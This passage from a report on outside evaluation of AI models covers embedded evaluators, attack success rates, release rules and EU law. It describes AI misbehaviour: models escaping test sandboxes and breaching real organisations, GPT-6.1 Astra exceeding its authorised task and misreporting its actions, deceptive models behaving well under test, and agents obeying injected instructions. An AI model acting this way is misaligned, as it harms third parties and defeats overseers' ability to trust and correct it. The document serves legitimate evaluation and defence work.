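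Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose a deployer will accept an agent only if fewer than 1% of attack attempts succeed. If the presumption is that the agent falls short of this standard, a tester who sees no successes at all needs $n$ attempts such that

$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

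which takes 299 attempts at the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing the agent. If the presumption is that the agent meets the standard, a tester who makes 100 attempts needs at least four successes to overturn it. A single success in 100 attempts overturns neither presumption, so the choice of presumption settles the result.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker stays the same. A better attack generator can raise the success rate soon after the audit. Deeper access doesn't remove that problem, but it can help a tester choose which 299 attempts to make.

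### Looking at training before it ends

The Hugging Face attack provided a new argument for deep access. Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, argued on 29 September 2026 that tests of a model's final version could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's.

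METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already criticised the focus on testing before release, including in past work by METR itself, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the buyer, but a model that developers use internally can do harm before it is released. Safety testing can itself be dangerous, since the Hugging Face attack happened during it, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out.

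Apollo Research gives two further reasons for evaluators to work inside the developer. First, models can increasingly detect tests, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Evaluators with white-box access might find evidence of this that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Second, in its case for assessing training runs, Apollo argues that an outsider can inspect secret material and publish only the conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing the material.

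Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could. It thinks outside specialists can make up for this by studying several developers and pooling what they learn, which works only if many developers let them in. Apollo stood to gain from the idea, and OpenAI named Apollo as an embedded assessor seven weeks after Apollo's September post. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the point about timing is hard to dispute for harm that happens during training or internal use.

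METR's October 2026 proposal is more specific about access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's request for "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. To investigate incidents, METR wants to examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

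The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of a short visit. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site, and six in the end. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more access, the team would have had more to read, so it would also have needed more people or more days.

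### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use.

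Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms in more detail. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. It withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, and the architecture of its models, since the evaluators may also work for competitors. It may share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

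Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see the risks in time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI laboratory will spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. He expects them to find real problems wherever they have time to look and to miss others elsewhere. His objection seems a fair reason not to be reassured when the team reports no problems on a subject, though it doesn't make the problems the team does find less credible.

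The right to publish is easier to judge because on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

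For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories it announced for the embedded team. The two may have come under different agreements. METR used its right to disclose that material had been redacted, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning, which is a serious loss because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

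Findings about injection should be easier to publish, except for attacks that work on many products. Once a company has repaired a flaw, describing the attack gives competitors little commercial advantage and may help them protect their own users, as Aim's account of EchoLeak did.

### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, depending on the assessment, they can have access to checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and documentation, and can talk to staff.

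The assignments are much narrower than that list. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
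- Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal computations of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

No one in the programme is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

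OpenAI also restricts conversations with staff more than Anthropic does. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, explains that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

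Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, employees who followed the October dispute may hesitate to tell an assessor something that isn't in the documents.

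### Accenture and the question of money

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, but says funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

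The objection to Accenture's appointment is that it already does business with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that AI companies don't own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that it accepts no payment that depends on its findings.

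Direct payment from Anthropic doesn't by itself break these conditions, since the letter rules out only payment tied to results. The joint business group is harder to reconcile with them, because an evaluator that helps sell Claude to large companies could lose business by reporting that Claude is unsafe, even if nobody at Anthropic pressures it. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is easier to meet, because Accenture is so large that it could do substantial business with Anthropic without depending on it.

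Accenture's business of setting up AI systems for companies and governments is also useful for injection tests, because its staff should know which tools customers connect to an agent and what they let the agent do. The non-profit evaluators have less reason to know this. A deployer might reasonably want to use Accenture's experience in the test but have someone else sign the report.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest other than payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments. METR does use access and model usage that companies provide. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about money but not about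 personal ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. By that definition, Accenture is an external auditor of Anthropic, while METR is closer to a third party. But even METR needs the company's permission to enter, and a company can decline to invite an evaluator back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a workable business model. Until it has one, evaluators will have to either take the companies' money or stay small.

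### What carries over to injection

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is useful for separating the needs of embedded evaluators from those of injection testers. The report assesses whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considers the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

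Motive is harder to assess than means or opportunity, and Apollo and METR want much of their access in order to assess it. An evaluator has to study what training rewarded, compare checkpoints and read the model's reasoning for signs of concealed aims. In an injection attack, the motive comes from an outsider who plants text for the agent to read. The tester can find out how readily the agent obeys that text by attacking the agent. The tester also has to assess the agent's means, which depend on its tools and permissions, and the attacker's opportunity, which depends on the safeguards.

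Apollo's objection to testing the final version is also much weaker here, because hostile emails will reach the released version and the main risk usually falls on the user, as with METR's cars and toys. An earlier test can still be useful because it leaves time to retrain the model before customers get it. But a tester who examined only a mid-training checkpoint would know little about the released agent, whose tools and filters might not have existed yet.

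CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent fits this reasoning, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team needed training data or months inside the company.

Several parts of embedded access would still help an injection tester:

| Access | Use in testing a shipped agent for injection |
|---|---|
| Source code of the product | High. Flaws in the software around a model can turn a hijacking into a takeover. |
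| Monitoring systems and their alerts | High. They show whether anyone would notice an attack. |
| Transcripts of incidents | High, if they include customers' sessions. |
| Conversations with engineers | Moderate. Engineers can explain odd behaviour and point to known weak spots. |
| Training data | Moderate. It can show whether the developer trained the model on the attacks in the test. |
| Weights and internal computations | Uncertain, since gradient-based attacks on agents have been unreliable. |
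| Checkpoints from training | Low. Outside attackers meet only the released version. |

METR asks for training code, whereas an injection tester would want the code that connects the model to a browser or a mailbox. Anthropic withholds customer data from METR, which probably does little to limit a study of models that misbehave inside the company. Withholding it could greatly limit an injection tester, because attacks on a shipped agent happen in customers' sessions. Anthropic has good privacy reasons for the exclusion, but it could run a tester's searches itself and return the suspicious passages with names and private details removed.

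The training data row matters because a developer can train its model to pass a known test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an outsider who unknowingly used similar attacks would get results that make the model look more secure than it is. A developer could search the training data for the tester's attacks and report any close matches, so the tester wouldn't have to read the whole set. However, the tester would have to reveal the attacks first.

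Models that recognise tests are a problem for both kinds of evaluator. An agent that becomes more careful when an office suite looks artificial will seem harder to hijack than it is. Evaluators can use white-box access to look for this, but an injection tester can often take the simpler route of running the attack in the real product, using accounts and documents that look ordinary.

Some embedded work already comes close to injection testing. METR and OpenAI recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and Accenture's tasks at Anthropic include red-teaming and testing safeguards. These evaluators could add planted text to their scenarios with little extra access. Each deployer's setup would still need a separate test.

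### When a test reaches real systems

Giving testers powerful models and realistic environments can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Tom's Guide describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026. Claude models in cybersecurity tests that should have had no connection to the open internet escaped the test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that there were three such organisations and traces the misconfigured tests back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

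A model in such a test has instructions to break into systems, and if the network is open, it may be unable to reliably tell a practice target from a real one. Injection tests carry a similar risk. If the simulated mailbox can send real email, a successful attack sends a real person's data to a real address. It is safest to block outside connections at the network level, because an attack may override an instruction telling the agent to stay inside. Someone should also try to escape the environment before the agent runs in it.

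Anthropic disclosed the cases at the end of July, more than three months after the earliest test may have begun. If the people who ran a test delete its records after a few weeks, nobody can reconstruct what happened if a problem is discovered later. A contract for outside testing could require both sides to keep transcripts, network logs and the environment's configuration for about a year, and could let an independent reviewer examine them. METR, which is now investigating Anthropic's cases, would need such records for the method it proposes. The contract should also specify who notifies an affected organisation, since that organisation had no say in the test and may not know that anything happened.

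The most detailed attempt to map the dangers of outside access comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. For Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, RUSI drew on 39 experts and held three workshops between October and December 2025. The framework lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
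- reconstruction of its capabilities from what an evaluator learns
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
- access that persists.

It then rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each risk, it proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles, such as giving each person only the access they need and ending it on a set date.

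That last principle is in tension with Apollo's wish for persistent access. Both can be met if access lasts a long time but ends on a set date unless both sides renew it. The bigger gap is that most of the seven risks concern damage to the developer's model or secrets. Hurel and colleagues do recognise that a stolen or manipulated model could be used as a weapon. But none of the categories, at least by name, obviously covers a correctly authorised test in which the agent breaks into a stranger's server. The framework also leaves out evaluations by government regulators and covers only closed models.

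Google supported the project, financially or otherwise, and the RUSI paper carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily Google's. Google has an interest in the subject because it would have to admit the evaluators. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. The RUSI paper says that unclear risks lead developers to restrict access too much, and it gives duties to both sides, so it doesn't read as an argument for keeping outsiders out. Still, developers could use its detailed account of the dangers of access to justify refusing it, and evaluators would be wise to ask for an equally detailed account of what a test would miss without that access.

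*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators may also need to hide unused tests from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model for them. This may be difficult for embedded evaluators who work on the developer's hardware, as the METR team at Anthropic does. A team testing an agent for prompt injection could develop some attacks on the developer's machines with full knowledge of the safeguards, keep a second set elsewhere, and run that set only after the developer has finalized the version it intends to ship.

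## How attack results enter release decisions

The developer decides whether to release a model, though outside testers can inform that decision. The developer usually publishes part of the evidence in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, cover prompt injection. Neither developer appears to have made release conditional on a prompt injection score.

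### What the cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for attacks from two sources. In OpenAI's own tests, built on GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The other test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions, against agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. With safeguards on, the average chance across scenarios that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

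Astra's failure rate is 0.21% or 8.5%, depending on the test. Counting explains part of the difference, since at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time if each had a 0.21% chance. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in its coding tool and in computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection evaluation, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations. The company's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from Opus 5, which may be the same problem. When a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, any hidden instructions arrive as part of the user's own message,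 which the model has good reason to trust.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among the outsiders who tested the model before release. The card cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research, which is a separate question from prompt injection.

Anthropic's results for earlier models show how much the choice of test matters. Some of them come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts its attacks to the target. SuperAlign, a personal analysis of Anthropic's figures, gives results for Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat reports on Opus 4.8:

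| Target of Shade's attacks | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | On | 2.09% |

Anyone who read only the coding result for Opus 4.6 would think the model couldn't be hijacked. The computer-use results may also rest on as few as 14 scenarios, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and 8 out of 14 is 57.1%. If so, the safeguards protected three scenarios.

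The same model can also get different scores on what looks like the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in the Opus 5 card, as Schneier on Security reported, both for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. According to TechFeed, the version used for Opus 5 had 1,130 attacks, so Gray Swan had changed the collection by September. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models. Under a rule that required a score below 25%, Sol would have passed on the Opus 5 card's figure and failed on OpenAI's.

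### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when this was unsafe. OpenAI had also made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

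These failures happened without an attacker, so a pass mark on prompt-injection tests wouldn't have caught them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but neither report gives a number for that bar. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed test or OpenAI's experts looked at the results and decided against releasing it.

OpenAI has some tests that can stop a model. The GPT-6 Astra card describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that a model undergoes before staff can use it internally. These evaluations also concern the model's own conduct.

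Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.2 Astra under 17 November, a short delay of seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. A developer that releases a new version every couple of months loses less by holding one back than a developer with one release a year, so it should find a strict rule easier to accept.

No public evidence shows that an outside tester's finding delayed any of these releases. Mint reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. OpenAI's card had described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and it's unclear whether the company knew of the finding by then.

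Outside testers have prompted changes to products without stopping their release. For example, reports from UK AISI led OpenAI to retrain filters for ChatGPT Agent. According to a blog post by amamreza786 (2025), a weak source, 16 of 110 attacks from OpenAI's red-teaming network exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds for that product. If so, OpenAI had a threshold for judging individual findings, which is different from a threshold for deciding whether to release the product.

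### Why a pass mark needs a number of attempts

Suppose that a company will release an agent only if its ASR is below 1%. An agent that gives way to 0.5% of attempts passes. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% per attempt in the 2026 competition, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5% per attempt, the chance is 59% after only ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% already covers 15 attempts, so using it as the per-attempt rate in this formula would count the attempts twice.

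Real attempts aren't independent, partly because successes cluster in the easier scenarios, as they did in CAISI's tests. For example, attacks on an agent might succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average rate is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts at each scenario would break only the weak one, which is 5% of scenarios rather than 39%. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of scenarios broken within $n$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$. This share is never higher than the formula gives for the average rate, and the two are equal only if every scenario is equally hard.

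Results for Opus 4.5 show this effect. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published in The Decoder, describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but gives far too high a rate for 100, by which point attacks have already succeeded in most of the easy scenarios.

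The formula isn't a safe upper limit either, because learning from earlier attempts, which helped the attacker in OpenAI's experiment, can push the success rate above it. According to VentureBeat, Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns. GPT-5.2 would therefore have met a 5% limit in the baseline test but far exceeded it in the multi-turn test. Those attacks sought harmful answers, but whether a system meets any pass mark similarly depends on the test used.

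Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 0.5% per attempt in the competition and 4.7% on the benchmark. The two used different scenarios and different attacks. A competition's rate includes every clumsy first try, while the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan rated as very strong. A pooled rate therefore describes the average entrant, but skilled attackers pose a greater risk to a deployer. In recent figures on Gray Swan's tracker, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of 4,508 people had any success, averaging 133 successes each. The tracker also counts each message as an attempt, so a single conversation can contain many attempts.

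The average success rate $p$ is still useful for estimating how many attacks will succeed. The expected number of successes in $n$ attempts is $n \times p$, even if the attempts depend on one another, as long as $p$ is the right average for those attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, a hundred attempts produce half a success on average, and a million produce 5,000. A developer with millions of users can plan around that number, but a company with one agent and one bank account cares more about whether any attempt succeeds at all.

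### What a release rule has to specify

A usable rule has to settle these questions before the results arrive. It might look like this for an agent that pays invoices, with numbers that are only illustrative:

| The rule specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model version, instructions, tools, payment limits and filters that will go into use |
| Attacker | A generator trained against this agent, and human testers who know its safeguards |
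| Attempts | 15 per scenario, because a supplier could send about that many invoices before someone became suspicious |
| Severity | No payment to an unapproved account in any of 149 scenarios; up to 5% for actions that staff can easily undo |
| Partial progress | A review whenever planted text makes the agent look up payment details, even if no money moves |
| Repair and retest | The successful attack, variations on it, and new attacks aimed at the repair |
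| New test | After any change to the model, tools, permissions or filters |

The figure of 149 scenarios comes from the same calculation that gave 299 attempts for a 1% limit. Here the limit is 2% of scenarios broken within 15 attempts, and $0.98^{149} \approx 0.049$. Published tests are often smaller. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but by the same reasoning the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Both calculations assume that the test scenarios resemble those the agent will encounter in use.

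CAISI's warning about averages also applies to release rules. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, averaged over 28 scenarios. A single scenario where attacks succeeded slightly more than half the time would produce that average even if the other 27 were completely secure. Setting a separate limit for each kind of action avoids this problem but requires more scenarios.

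Specifying the attacker is harder, because there is no agreed scale of attacker strength. A rule can at least name the attack generator, its training, its access and its budget. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk because it came from an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques. The same rate from a fixed list of old attacks would be worse, since a determined attacker would start with those. In its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it hadn't used in training. A rule for prompt injection could require the same.

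The release rule should take partial progress into account, because an agent that stops one step before making a payment may take that step next time. A trajectory progress score can measure this, provided that the tester first subtracts the progress the agent makes without planted text. Partial progress is probably better treated as a reason to run more attempts than as grounds for failing the agent.

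To check repairs, OpenAI combines internal and external red-teaming with regression tests, which rerun the jailbreaks that earlier testers found. These tests take little effort to run and catch old faults that come back. Passing them doesn't prove that a repair has removed the underlying weakness, so the release rule also needs an attacker who develops new attacks against the repaired agent.

A product update can make a new test necessary even if the model stays the same. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. An always-on agent can read more outside content than one that starts when a user asks, so a patient attacker may get many more attempts. The 15 attempts in the original test may therefore be too few.

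### A fixed limit or expert judgement

A fixed limit, published beforehand, makes it harder for people who want to ship to dismiss a disappointing result. Once a launch date is public and customers are waiting, experts can almost always find a reason why such a result doesn't matter. Outsiders can also check whether the company kept to a published limit. The limit gives outside testers some power too, because if the developer hasn't said what result would stop a release, a tester who breaks the agent can only hope that the developer finds the result alarming.

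The main practical difficulty is that tests become less useful over time. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. A release limit tied to such a test would let every model through. A developer can also train on attacks similar to those in the test, which raises the score more than it improves the agent. Relying on judgment instead also draws criticism. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests for dangerous autonomy, a different subject from injection, no longer separate models and that the company is going on "vibes".

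A strict limit can also leave users worse off. If OpenAI had required an attack success rate below 5% within 15 attempts, GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) would have failed, and its users would have stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol (27.0%). Requiring each model to beat its predecessor would avoid this, but it would also have allowed Astra's release at 20%. Comparing success rates also ignores that customers may trust a more capable model with more. If they let Astra make payments that they never let Sol make, attacks could cause larger losses even at a lower success rate.

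It may be better to apply the limit to individual permissions than to the whole model. If an agent fails the test for payments, the company could still release it with the payment tool switched off, or with a person approving each transfer. The company would then give up much less by enforcing a fixed limit for severe, irreversible actions. Experts would still need to judge new kinds of attack and results near the limit. The company could let them tighten the limit freely but require a published reason for loosening it. GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason to let experts keep the power to stop a release, since injection scores don't measure the problems it had.

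### The deployer's own decision

A company that builds an agent on another developer's model has to decide separately whether to release it. The company may have a system card for the model but none for the finished product, which has its own instructions, mailbox, payment system and staff. A good score in the model's card may also depend on safeguards that the developer applies in its own products, so the company has to ask which of those safeguards it will get.

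Published scores are most useful for ruling models out. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's attack success rates within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter points out that companies that self-host an open-weight model need to know how it behaves by default. They have to supply any safeguards themselves, and few could make up for a 94.3% rate with their own filter. A deployer choosing between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 2.5%, might as well decide on price.

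Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, largely matched Anthropic's leading models in tests with adaptive attackers. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. A deployer whose agent needs only a few well-defined tools might reasonably choose Haiku to save money.

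How the deployer sets up the agent can matter as much as which model it chooses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval:

| Share of tests with the outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
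| Data sent out improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The older model with the policy did almost as well on transactions as the newer one without it, but the policy made no real difference to Astra on data leaks. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, not to simulate an attacker, and planted text might cause an agent to skip the approval. A deployer can prevent that by making the payment system require approval whatever the agent decides. PYMNTS describes a Microsoft method called FIDES that works on a similar principle. It tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to block its misuse.

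The deployer needs its own test, with accounts and documents that resemble the real ones. The deployer can't retrain a closed model, so it will mostly make repairs by changing tools, permissions and filters. But it can release the agent in stages more easily than a developer that sells to everyone. An invoice agent could start by drafting payments for staff to approve, then pay known suppliers up to a small limit. It would get wider authority only after withstanding an attack at each stage. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the agent should go back to drafting until the deployer retests it.

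## What laws and voluntary accords require of outside testing

No law discussed here requires a company to have an outsider attack its invoice agent before the agent starts paying bills. The European Union and several American states include outside checks in their AI rules, but those rules mostly apply to developers of the largest models, and some of the checks review a company's procedures without anyone attacking its products.

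### Two kinds of check

Suppose a developer's published safety policy promises to test every new model for prompt injection and have a senior manager review the results. A compliance auditor asks for the test records and the minutes of the review, and passes the company if both are in order. An adversarial tester instead plants instructions in an invoice and checks whether the agent sends any money.

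The company can pass the audit even if anyone could steal from its agent, because it never promised a robust agent in the policy. It can also fail if the manager skipped the review, even when the agent is very secure.

An auditor with a company's records can often tell whether it forgot to test an agent, tested it badly, or saw the result and shipped anyway, which a red team can't learn by breaking the agent. But only an adversarial test finds new execution vulnerabilities, so it matters whether a law requires an audit or an adversarial test.

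### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model that took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but doesn't specify who does the testing.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details of the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies choose whether to sign the Code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, so signatories have less to prove.

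Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to testing it themselves. Where appropriate, these evaluators should get:

- token probabilities, gradients and the model's internal activations
- the model's written-out reasoning
- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- enough time, computing power and engineering support.

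This list covers most of the access levels set out at the start, although "where appropriate" leaves the developer plenty of room to refuse. It doesn't mention tool-call traces, but the Code also requires evaluations to match how people will use the model, with equivalent tools. An evaluator could reasonably argue that this is impossible without seeing the tool calls.

The Code comes close to setting a minimum strength for the attacker. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and tests of safeguards must use state-of-the-art techniques. The Code does not restrict which family the attacking model comes from. A tester who relied on a fixed list of old attacks would not meet these requirements, whichever model had written them.

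Another provision bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluators' express permission. This is especially useful for injection tests because it keeps a developer from training on the attacks before the next test.

### When a developer can skip the outside evaluation

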